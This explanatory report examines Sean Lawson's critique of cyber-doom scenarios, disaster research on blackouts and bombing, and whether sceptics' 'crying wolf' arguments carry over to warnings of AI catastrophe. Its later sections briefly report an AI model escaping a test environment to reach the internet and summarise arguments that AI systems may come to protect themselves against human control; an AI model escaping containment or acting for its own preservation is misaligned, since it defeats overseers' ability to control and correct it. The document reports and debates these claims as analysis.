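# Sean Lawson's critique of cyber-doom rhetoric and the debate over AI risk

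## Cyber-doom scenarios and Sean Lawson's work on them

A cyber-doom scenario is a hypothetical story in which a cyberattack destroys vital infrastructure (power, water, banking, transport), causing economic, social or even civilizational collapse. The term comes from Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a political scientist who wrote a history of American cybersecurity policy in 2007. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, adopted the term and spent much of the following decade arguing that such stories are unrealistic and lead to bad policy. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) traces these stories to the United States of the early 1990s, where they appeared alongside slogans such as "cyber-Pearl Harbor" and "cyber-Armageddon". Lawson later used the term "cyber-doom rhetoric" for the stories, slogans and analogies together.

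Lawson's critique is now relevant beyond cybersecurity because sceptics answer warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same terms. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly what Lawson claimed.

### The plot and its changing villain

Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, describes a story with few variations. An attacker gets into the computers that run a vital system and blacks out a region, crashes trains or aircraft, opens dam floodgates, or causes a reactor to melt down. Because modern infrastructures depend on one another, the first failure causes others, in what planners call a cascading failure. The economy then stops and, in the darker versions, ordered society breaks down. Lawson calls these economic and social consequences second-order effects, to distinguish them from the technical damage, and most of his argument is about them.

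The futurist Alvin Toffler described an early cyber-doom scenario in 1994. He predicted that terrorists or rogue states could shut down the American banking system by feeding signals into its computers from Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang, and so would not need to blow up the World Trade Center. He quoted an unnamed former intelligence official as saying, "Give me $1 million and 20 people and I will shut down America." In February 2010 CNN televised Cyber ShockWave, a war game in which a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spread among mobile phones and eventually caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure. In a book published the same year, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake described a far more destructive cyberattack, which destroys or seriously disrupts all US infrastructure within fifteen minutes and kills thousands of people.

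These scenarios vary in severity. Toffler's ends with a paralysed economy and Clarke and Knake's with ruined cities, while other speakers whom Lawson cites compared a future cyberattack to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly a quarter of a million people, or thought that "global civilization" was at stake. Lawson uses "cyber-doom" loosely, to cover everything from serious economic losses upward. Doubting that an attack could end a society is very different from doubting that it could cost billions of dollars, and Lawson's evidence applies mainly to the most severe scenarios.

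People who warned of cyber-doom cited events that were much smaller than the disasters they described. Ene Ergma, the speaker of the Estonian parliament, likened the 2007 attacks on her country's networks to a nuclear explosion. Lawson contrasts this with the assessment of a scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which the alliance founded in response to those attacks. The scientist concluded that the immediate effects were minimal or nonexistent and that no critical service was permanently affected.

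The supposed attacker kept changing. In the 1980s the main worry was foreign spies, who might exploit America's growing dependence on computers to steal secrets. In the 1990s experts began to write about terrorists who would bring down civilian infrastructure, and the collapse plot became a fixture. The focus moved to hostile states early in the George W. Bush administration, back to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to states again before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Saddam Hussein's Iraq joined the list of countries with a supposed cyberwar capability. By 2009 policy documents had returned to theft, describing states that worked directly or through "patriotic hackers" and organized crime to take intellectual property and government secrets, although the scenarios in circulation still ended in collapse.

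Lawson reads the changing list of enemies as a sign of persistent ambiguity about what the threat was. The list only suggests this, because a vulnerable system is vulnerable whoever attacks it, and Toffler had left the attacker unspecified from the start. It better supports the narrower inference that the story never depended on evidence about any particular enemy, since the enemy was replaced at least four times and the story survived.

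### The critics' vocabulary

Threat inflation, a term from the study of foreign policy, means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Brito and Watkins (2012) brought it into the cybersecurity debate in an article for the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Thierer (2013) gives a small example in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had disabled a pump at a water utility in Springfield, Illinois. A state intelligence centre issued a report on the intrusion, the *Washington Post* ran the story, and a congressman sponsoring a bill to regulate utilities called it a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor travelling in Russia had logged in to check the system, and that the pump had broken down for ordinary electrical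 and mechanical reasons.

Securitization is the process by which speakers turn an issue into a security threat that seems to justify exceptional measures. Lawson takes the idea from the Copenhagen School of security studies, whose members analyse such talk almost as grammar. In their analysis, a speaker has to name both a culprit (the "threat subject") and the thing in danger (the "referent object"). This is why Lawson is interested in how the named culprit changes.

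A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act. Thierer sets out the cybersecurity version: cyberattacks are growing more sophisticated, and eventually one will be catastrophic; unless the government regulates digital networks soon, the country will be open to such an attack; therefore the government should regulate them comprehensively. He is too quick to treat such arguments as fallacies or as resting on myths, because a sound fire warning has the same form. The argument's strength depends on whether the premises are true and whether the proposed remedy would help. The remedy also matters to psychologists, who use the term "efficacy" for the audience's belief that the recommended response works and that they can carry it out. Critics use the term "technopanic" for an intense public or political reaction that grows out of fear of a new technology and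 that they think is out of proportion.

### What Lawson published

Lawson came to the subject from the history of science and of military thought. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, published his first long treatment of cyber-doom scenarios as a working paper in 2011. He published a revised version, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* in 2013. In the 2011 paper he mentioned speculation that Israel had used a worm called Stuxnet against Iranian nuclear facilities. By 2013, reporting had implicated both Israel and the United States. Lawson kept the same thesis, even though he now had to account for a real attack by states on a nuclear site.

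Lawson also argued his case in public. The University of Utah's *Research Statement* for him lists many columns he wrote for Forbes in 2011 and 2012, including one that accused the Secretary of Homeland Security of using Hurricane Sandy "to hype cyber threat". In 2016 he turned from the content of the warnings to their effect on audiences, in a study of fear appeals with Sara Yeo, Ethan Green and Haoran Yu, which the four presented at the NATO centre's conference in Tallinn. He and Michael Middleton also traced the use of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" analogy in the American debate from 1991 to 2016. They presented that study in 2016 and published it in 2019.

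In *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, Lawson (2020) widens the subject from scenarios to cyber-doom rhetoric in general. After an introduction, he traces the rhetoric from *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a nuclear war, to "cyber Pearl Harbor". The next three chapters cover the fear of technology, the exaggerated expectation of panic and collapse, and the dangers of the rhetoric itself. The sixth covers what he calls cyber-enabled political warfare, and the seventh draws lessons. The sixth chapter reflects his view that the country did have cyber problems, but different ones from those in the doom scenarios.

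### His three claims

Lawson has argued since 2011 that cyber-doom scenarios are the newest form of an old Western fear of technology-out-of-control, the belief that technology follows its own course beyond human direction. People once said similar things about the telegraph. He also argues that research on real disasters does not support the collapse these scenarios predict, since both infrastructures and communities have shown more resilience (the capacity to absorb damage, improvise and recover) than planners assumed. Finally, he argues that the scenarios do harm, because officials who expect war and social breakdown turn to military, centralized and controlling policies that work badly.

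Lawson supposed, for the sake of argument, that an attacker could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure on a mass scale by cyber means alone, and asked whether society would then fall apart. Other critics had said that a devastating cyberattack was impossible, or that the people predicting one had something to sell. Lawson was sympathetic to both objections but set them aside. His argument therefore does not depend on hackers being weak, and better hacking tools alone would not refute it. To refute it, someone would have to show that the damage could be so widespread or last so long that people's ordinary ability to cope would fail.

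The history of telegraph scares cannot settle whether a present warning is false, because an old fear can be correct. The case against such a warning has to rest on the disaster research. The complaint about policy could be right even if the scenarios were fairly plausible, because a real danger can still provoke a foolish response.

Lawson still wanted the United States to secure its infrastructure and prepare for a possible large cyberattack. But he argued that war and disaster stories focus attention on the least likely part of the problem and may draw money and thought away from crime, espionage and technical failure.

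### What warnings of AI catastrophe assert

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Undark reported that the signatories included a member of Congress, many technology executives and hundreds of self-identified AI scientists. The statement gives no mechanism for extinction, and people have very different ones in mind.

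Some worries about AI concern misuse, meaning harm that people do with its help. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* discusses the obvious case, an AI-enabled break-in at a nuclear facility or a power grid. This is the cyber-doom scenario with a stronger tool for the attacker. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI makes the familiar sceptical reply that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, a large sum but far too small to change the world.

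Loss of control is a different fear, that AI systems will act against human intentions and people will be unable to stop or correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have made the starkest case for it. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky believes that future systems could think and plan better than the smartest humans, and that humanity will fail to invent ways to steer their goals well enough to keep them from killing everyone. This scenario does not involve malice. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) collects such statements in order to criticise them. It quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it combined competence with the wrong goals. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who expects competition to favour AI systems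 that protect themselves, while people have every incentive to give such systems more power.

Critics sometimes conflate the misuse of AI with the loss of control over it. In his RUSI essay *AI and Cyber* (2025), Tom Johansmeyer likens fear of AI to the earlier fear of cyberwar and says the Center for AI Safety called the potential *misuse* of AI an extinction risk. The center's statement was not limited to misuse, and Hendrycks's own argument is about losing control. The distinction matters for any comparison with Lawson because a person causes the harm in a cyber-doom scenario, and Lawson has to argue that a partly hidden fear of runaway technology makes the story compelling. A loss-of-control scenario openly assumes runaway technology, so pointing out the fear tells the people who hold it nothing new.

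### Lawson and the AI debate

Lawson's known work on AI concerns how people can use it to manipulate others. His university publication list, which runs to August 2023, contains two items about AI, both written with Robert Gehl: a handbook chapter on robots and social engineering, and an article for The Conversation. In the article, *Chatbots can be used to create manipulative content* (2023), Gehl and Lawson divide a manipulation campaign into gathering information on targets, constructing a false role, and engaging the target with talk that is indifferent to truth. They argue that AI can automate each stage and so increase the pace and volume of disinformation. They recommend privacy rules, tougher penalties for data leaks, open funding of political advertising, and media literacy. They do not discuss extinction or loss of control over AI.

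No direct citation of Lawson has turned up in the writing on AI catastrophe, but his work is linked to it indirectly. Brito and Watkins cited his 2011 paper in their article on threat inflation. Thierer, then their colleague at Mercatus, drew on their work in his own article when discussing cybersecurity fears. Ten years later, Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) cited that article and used the idea of threat inflation to criticize people who call too many technological harms "existential". The primer by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also takes its definition of a technopanic from Thierer's earlier article.

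That is weak evidence of influence. Johansmeyer compares cyberwar and AI at length without mentioning Lawson, and he could have reached his view independently by looking back on the same thirty years of cyber warnings. The two critiques are similar in their arguments.

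## Old fears of technology and the interests behind warnings

Before Lawson, scholars of cyberterrorism had noticed that the attacks people imagined were far larger than those that had happened. Some explained the gap by saying that cyberattack combines old fears of terrorism, the unknown and new technology. Lawson took up the fear of technology. He argues that many people in the nineteenth century thought invention was the key to human progress, but that over the twentieth century people came to doubt that anyone could control their inventions. He takes the idea of technology-out-of-control from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who described it in 1977. The historian Leo Marx traced this sense of lost control to a change in what technology meant, from single devices made by single inventors to vast systems run by distant organizations. People who depend on systems they cannot understand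 feel that they have lost their say in how they live.

### Radio, the telegraph and the bomber

The US Navy was slow to adopt radio, partly because amateurs could listen to its messages. Amateurs could also transmit on the same frequencies, which let them drown out military messages or send false information to ships. The Navy tried to have them banned from the airwaves, but it made progress only in 1912, after reports that amateur interference may have hampered the rescue of survivors from the *Titanic*. The government then confined amateurs to short waves, and during the First World War it banned their broadcasts entirely.

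The telegraph and telephone made people worry about what the historian Robert MacDougall calls "action at a distance", the ability to affect lives elsewhere without being seen. Many people in the early twentieth century feared that the wires would encourage gambling and help organized crime, and even that "wire devils" could use the telegraph to crash the American economy. The plot against American banks that Toffler described in 1994 closely resembles this last fear.

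Military planners saw society's dependence on such networks as a weakness that bombing could exploit. The British theorist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1925 that a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden blow from the air could overwhelm it, and he compared its communications to exposed nerves. In the United States, Major William Sherman argued in 1926 that the very quality of modern industry made it vulnerable to bombing. Both expected near-instant paralysis, as cyberwar theorists later would, but bombing did not bring the quick victories.

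These cases resemble cyber-doom, but they do not all show the same fear. The Navy had a practical complaint about interference, while the fears of wire devils and bomber crews were about people who meant harm. The fear of technology out of control fits best where nobody could name a villain. Lawson reports that the interdependence of technology, agriculture and national finance was enough by itself to make people anxious. He adds, correctly, that neither wire devils nor hackers caused the economic troubles of 1929 or 2008. But in both years an interdependent financial system failed from within, so people were at least partly right to think it fragile, even though they blamed the wrong culprit.

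### Who spread "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Old fears of technology may explain why audiences are receptive to warnings of cyber-doom, but they do not explain who keeps repeating those warnings. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, examined this question using rhetorical analysis (close reading of how speakers use a comparison) and content analysis (systematic classification of what texts say). They found that the meaning of the Pearl Harbor comparison hardly changed in 25 years. It referred to a physical catastrophe caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. Government officials drove most of the concern, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would attack and often gave no supporting evidence.

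Lawson and Middleton named individual officials in a shorter piece for the defence news site C4ISRNET, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019). Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense, had been warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor since at least 2012 and had just done so again. Not all officials agreed with him. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in the months before Russia's 2016 operations that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. Lawson and Middleton think the comparison survives partly because infrastructure security is a genuine concern, and partly because politicians who find that a little fear gets attention assume that more fear will get more attention.

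The study shows that a claim can circulate for decades without much evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the claim was inflated. Brito and Watkins adopted a definition by the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, which measures inflation against what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Judging whether a claim was inflated therefore requires that analysis, which a count of who said what cannot replace.

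### The same argument about AI

Johansmeyer thinks that fear of AI is following the same path as fear of cyberwar. His RUSI essay starts the earlier story in 1993, when few people were online and the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt announced that cyberwar was coming. The idea went largely unchallenged for nearly twenty years, until the scholar Thomas Rid argued that cyberwar had never happened, was not happening and probably never would. Popular fear of it kept growing anyway. Johansmeyer sees a sign of the same pattern in AI warnings' heavy use of words like "could" and "may", which he takes to mean that the writers lack experience and are extrapolating.

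That is a poor test, because anyone writing honestly about an event that has not happened must use the conditional. Johansmeyer does so himself when he warns that treating AI as a security threat too early "could even lead to unnecessary escalation". He also says that people fear extinction by AI despite evidence to the contrary, but the evidence he gives concerns cyberwar and cyber defence.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took part in the debates over both cyber-doom and AI risk. Lawson and Middleton quote him to argue against the fixation on infrastructure attacks, and Johansmeyer quotes him calling cyber catastrophe imaginary. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His list includes the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine,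 the population bomb, peak oil, and a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. He replies to the last that Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years.

The pandemic is an odd example, since the pundit was right that one was coming. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he says did put whole societies at existential risk. This damages his argument more, because it means that, by his own account, people who feared a civilization-ending technology have been right once. He traces the fear of AI to nuclear weapons, through films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*.

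Other critics examine the people who issue the warnings. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues published their history of the AI technopanic in May 2024, a year after two open letters had made extinction a mainstream topic. The first, published in March 2023 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement that May. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, allusions to *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls that don't mention their drawbacks. They also distinguish two groups of promoters. The "Panic-as-a-Business" group says that AI will wipe out humanity and that all resources should go to preventing it. Companies that practice "AI Panic Marketing" say that they are building something godlike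 and point to how much they spend on controlling it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that the label "technopanic" does not make the technology harmless.

Thierer's 2013 article, the source of their definition, quotes Lawson on the resilience of technological and social systems in a passage about how to respond to cyberattacks. But Thierer had been writing about technopanics since 2009, two years before Lawson's working paper, and seems to have reached his view of technological fears on his own.

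The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that any discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) must begin with the incentives, chiefly financial, to overhype it. He calls this securitization, using the word more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, and gives the example of cybersecurity, where people exaggerated catastrophic war and gave too little attention to everyday espionage. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Promises of paradise and threats of apocalypse both help to sell the same products. AI companies, he says, also lobby for safety rules that would hinder upstart competitors, while defence contractors profit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race.

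Lindsay also argues that AI systems have no stake in anything and cannot make moral or institutional commitments. On 24 November 2025 he put the chance of AGI, which he defined as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area, at "approximately zero" by 2027, 2030 or 2041. In the year since, AI has taken a larger part in building its own successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the result may not carry over to more complex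 real-world work. Lindsay's "approximately zero" was far too confident for a date as late as 2041, although this evidence does not prove that AGI will arrive by any particular date.

### What a record of false alarms is worth

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a fear because it is old or because it is useful to the person who voices it. The record of past alarms is still some evidence, however, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can change our confidence in a new one.

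Suppose that 1 new technology in 100 is catastrophic. People raise the alarm over 90% of the catastrophic ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 technologies, 10 are then catastrophic and 9 of those cause alarm, while 990 are harmless and 297 of those cause alarm. Somebody who knows only that people are alarmed about a given technology should put the chance of catastrophe at

9 / (9 + 297) ≈ 2.9%

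In this imaginary world, 97 of every 100 alarms are false, yet alarm still raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2.9%, because people are three times as likely to panic over a catastrophic technology as over a harmless one. Alarm is therefore weak evidence of danger. If people panicked equally over every technology, alarm would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 1%. A history of technopanics could establish no more than that. Alarm would count as evidence against danger only if harmless technologies frightened people more easily than catastrophic ones, and a list of failed warnings does not show that. Such a list also could never include a correct warning of extinction, since nobody would be left to add it.

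People who take the AI warnings seriously also dispute the sceptics' claim that somebody has expected every new technology since the railway to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires after a series of fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm. Some people did think in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but the physicists who knew most about it said it was safe. AI researchers have no such reassuring consensus, and many are worried themselves. The year 2000 computer bug, another example sceptics often use, caused little disruption largely because programmers had spent years fixing it.

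The charge of "crying wolf" can also mean that people have already predicted AI catastrophes that failed to happen. Defenders of the warnings ask for examples, and good ones are scarce. The 2023 letter called for a pause but did not predict that the next model would kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. This defense is mostly sound, but a warning with no date can never be proven wrong, and some campaigners proposed strict controls on models that now look small.

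A more careful sceptic can accept the arithmetic and ask what it would justify. An estimate of 2.9% based only on other people's alarm is flimsy, and some of the proposed remedies are drastic. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Thierer would require a strong justification before governments regulate information technology, and would put every proposed rule through a cost-benefit test. But a cost-benefit test also includes the size of the loss. Even a small chance of extinction could justify paying for safety research and independent testing, while bombing would require far better evidence. That evidence has to come from technical work on whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, and sceptics have to answer it with technical work too.

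### Who warns, and what they stand to gain

The cyber warnings came mostly from officials, and critics suspected security firms and defence contractors of profiting from them. The people warning about AI include academic researchers, nonprofits and the companies that build the systems. Unlike security firms that talk up the threat from hackers, AI companies that warn of extinction are describing their own products. In September 2026, a new wave of such warnings drew many suspicious replies. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who say their products could destroy humanity really mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and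 AI weapons while executives get rich.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives warned of future catastrophe because the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and they wanted politicians to think less about discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that this would be an unusual strategy. When American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they decided to answer the evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. His evidence for the executives' motive is mainly the timing, along with the fact that none of those who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed one. The tobacco comparison also gives some reason to take the warnings seriously, because if companies with a dangerous product nearly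 always deny the danger, a company that announces it is acting against the usual interest.

The theory that AI warnings are a sales tactic fits individual employees less well than executives. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, objects that two Anthropic researchers offered no evidence for their fears: Jacob Coxon, who resigned over the risk of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone in about the next ten years at 10%. Asking for evidence is fair, but Coxon's resignation makes it harder to read his warning as advertising for the company. Jones also wrote, on 8 October, that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Four weeks later, METR published its finding that AI was speeding up the people who build AI. That falls short of AI improving itself unaided, but it is relevant evidence.

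Commercial interest can also make a company sound calmer than it should. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. The understatement need not have been deliberate, but a company that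 wanted only to advertise its models' power would have reported the speed-up as twofold.

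## Whether a catastrophic attack would make society collapse

Lawson grants that hackers could wreck a country's infrastructure and disputes only the claim that society would then collapse. To test that claim, he looks at how people behaved after bombs, storms or technical faults wrecked infrastructure.

### Bombed cities, blackouts and evacuations

The Second World War tested the interwar theory of air power. It destroyed more cities than any other conflict, yet, as the historian Josef Konvitz wrote, "the cities didn't die". Britain, Germany and Italy increased their electricity generation. American and British investigators who studied the bombed populations found terrible suffering, but little chaos and no serious looting problem. Bombing tended to make civilians angrier and more determined.

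In Hiroshima, the extreme case, survivors were searching for trapped people and helping one another away from the fires within minutes of the explosion. Within a day, some districts had electricity again, a steel company had resumed work with a fifth of its staff, and employees of the city's twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments. Lawson takes this account from the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, a pioneer of disaster research. The US military began funding that research early in the Cold War because it feared that American civilians would collapse under atomic attack, but the researchers kept finding the opposite. They define panic as fear so strong that people stop reasoning, abandon one another and make their own situation worse. It is rare in groups, and survivors usually start the rescue work themselves.

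The blackout of August 2003 comes closer to what cyber-doom scenarios describe. It cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. A sociologist observing New Yorkers at the time saw no panic or rise in crime, and at most junctions residents were directing traffic within minutes, often with no police in sight. New York had also come through several blackouts in the 1930s without much disruption, but air-power theorists dismissed that evidence, arguing that a deliberate attack would be different. The 2003 blackout bears on their argument because many people at first suspected terrorism.

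On 11 September 2001, volunteers improvised an evacuation of nearly half a million people from Lower Manhattan. The Congressional Research Service later concluded that the losses from the attacks were too small to have a measurable effect on the country's productive capacity. Hurricane Katrina is a harder case for Lawson, who admits that some people looted. But Quarantelli found that helpful behaviour far outweighed antisocial behaviour and kept the New Orleans area from total disorganization. The national economy carried on despite severe damage to the regional economy.

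Lawson infers from these cases that a cyberattack would probably not make society collapse. If destroying whole cities from the air did not do so, an attack through computers, which would probably destroy much less, should not either. Likewise, a "cyber-9/11" would probably kill fewer people than the real one, which the country survived. The inference is sound only if a cyberattack would be milder than these disasters in every way that affects recovery. It would almost certainly do less physical damage, but it might affect as wide an area or last as long.

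### How wide and how long

The 2003 blackout lasted two days, and Katrina devastated one region. In both cases, repair crews, money and supplies could come from places the disaster had missed. In Clarke and Knake's scenario, the attack hits the whole country at once, so no unaffected region could send help. The bombing of Germany and Japan answers this objection better, since it lasted years and covered whole countries. But the bombers had to destroy cities one after another, which gave governments time to move people and factories, and a household in 1943 could manage without electronic payments or a mobile phone network.

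Lawson's cases do not cover the worst scenarios, but that is not evidence for those scenarios. Engineers can often restart a hacked system if its machinery is intact, which they could not do with a bombed power station. Lawson's evidence puts the burden on anyone who predicts months of paralysis to explain what would stop engineers from restarting the systems.

Events since 2011 mostly support Lawson, though some of them test a different claim. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about as much as the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout, and no society collapsed. In October 2026 people predicted a "cybergeddon" from a software flaw called PHP2Shell, but it did not happen. In *Weekly Update 527*, the security researcher Troy Hunt (2026) explains that he took days to find a single break-in that anyone could reliably attribute to the flaw. He also rejects the explanation that a prompt response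 saved everyone, because a great many abandoned websites stayed open to attack and attackers still did little with them. This is good evidence that the warning was exaggerated, but it doesn't show how people cope with real damage, because there was hardly any.

### Deaths without disorder

Lawson called the human and social consequences of the 2003 blackout "quite minor". He wrote that it caused few, if any, deaths, and added in a footnote that one report put the number as high as eleven. Lewis went further and said it caused no casualties, but later research contradicts both accounts.

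In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell compared the number of people who died in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number a statistical model predicted from the weather, the season, the day of the week and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, or about 90 extra deaths in all. Accidents caused 12 of these and heart and circulatory conditions 38. Pharmacies had closed, ambulances were slow and medical equipment at home had stopped working. The city had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell found that mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of the month, whereas it should have dipped if the blackout had killed people who were about to die anyway. A chart in the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*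 shows the same spike.

Lawson's eleven deaths were for the whole blackout, while these 90 were in one city of about 8 million people. At New York's rate, the toll among all 50 million people affected would have been

90 × 50/8 ≈ 560

This is a rough guide and probably too high, because New Yorkers rely unusually heavily on lifts and on electric pumps that carry water up tall buildings.

A second measurement comes from the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Officials counted eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of this excess. A separate analysis of Spain's daily death records, *Exploring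 all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found a similar pattern, with 84 extra deaths on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second. Portugal had no clear increase, and Konstantinoudis and Riou found none in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have. The weather was mild, and Spain's grid was meeting 99% of demand by seven the next morning.

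These deaths do not support the prediction that society would collapse. Both observations of New York are probably right, since ninety people can die at home while their neighbours calmly direct traffic outside. But the deaths show that Lawson measured harm badly. He looked for panic, looting and economic ruin, whereas a blackout kills mainly by interrupting care for people who are already ill. A longer blackout could kill a great many people without any breakdown of order, and evidence that crowds behave well would give little warning of those deaths.

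### Lawson on AI companies' scenarios

Lawson has since applied his critique to AI. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe, which they expected within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) calls this a replay of the script that cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public is bound to panic. He traces such exercises to RAND, which in 1996 published one called "The Day After... in Cyberspace II". In its scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson notes that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He objects to companies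 using these stories to influence Congress, not to contingency planning itself.

The companies' scenario is a cyberattack that uses AI, so Lawson's older argument applies almost unchanged. AI weakens that argument only if it makes the damage more widespread or longer-lasting than in the disasters he studied. There is some reason to think it could, and most of the public evidence concerns one model.

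### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, with possibly severe results for economies and public safety, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore gave access to a group of large technology companies, one bank and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software,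 so they could fix their own systems first.

Some readers took this to mean that cyber-doom had arrived. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the model might be the most destructive cyberweapon in history. He quotes Hendrycks, who worried that the model would make it much easier for people outside governments to take down power plants and water systems, many of which run on software that nobody has updated for years. Goldstein also calls the episode a "crisis of control", partly because the model had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. His argument therefore does not separate misuse from loss of control.

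Lusthaus (2026) recounts in *Mythical Threats* that others called the news a "nothingburger". The computer scientist Cal Newport made a fuller case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. He pointed out that Anthropic's previous model had already found over 500 unknown flaws, and that Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on a standard test, compared with its predecessor's 66.6%, which looked to him like ordinary progress. He also cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all identified a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader, quoting the experimenters' own report, replied under the article that they had given those models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. The objection is serious, since finding the right few lines among millions is most of the work of finding a flaw. The AI critic Gary Marcus was also doubtful,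 but less sure. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the danger was smaller than advertised and still praised Anthropic for holding the model back.

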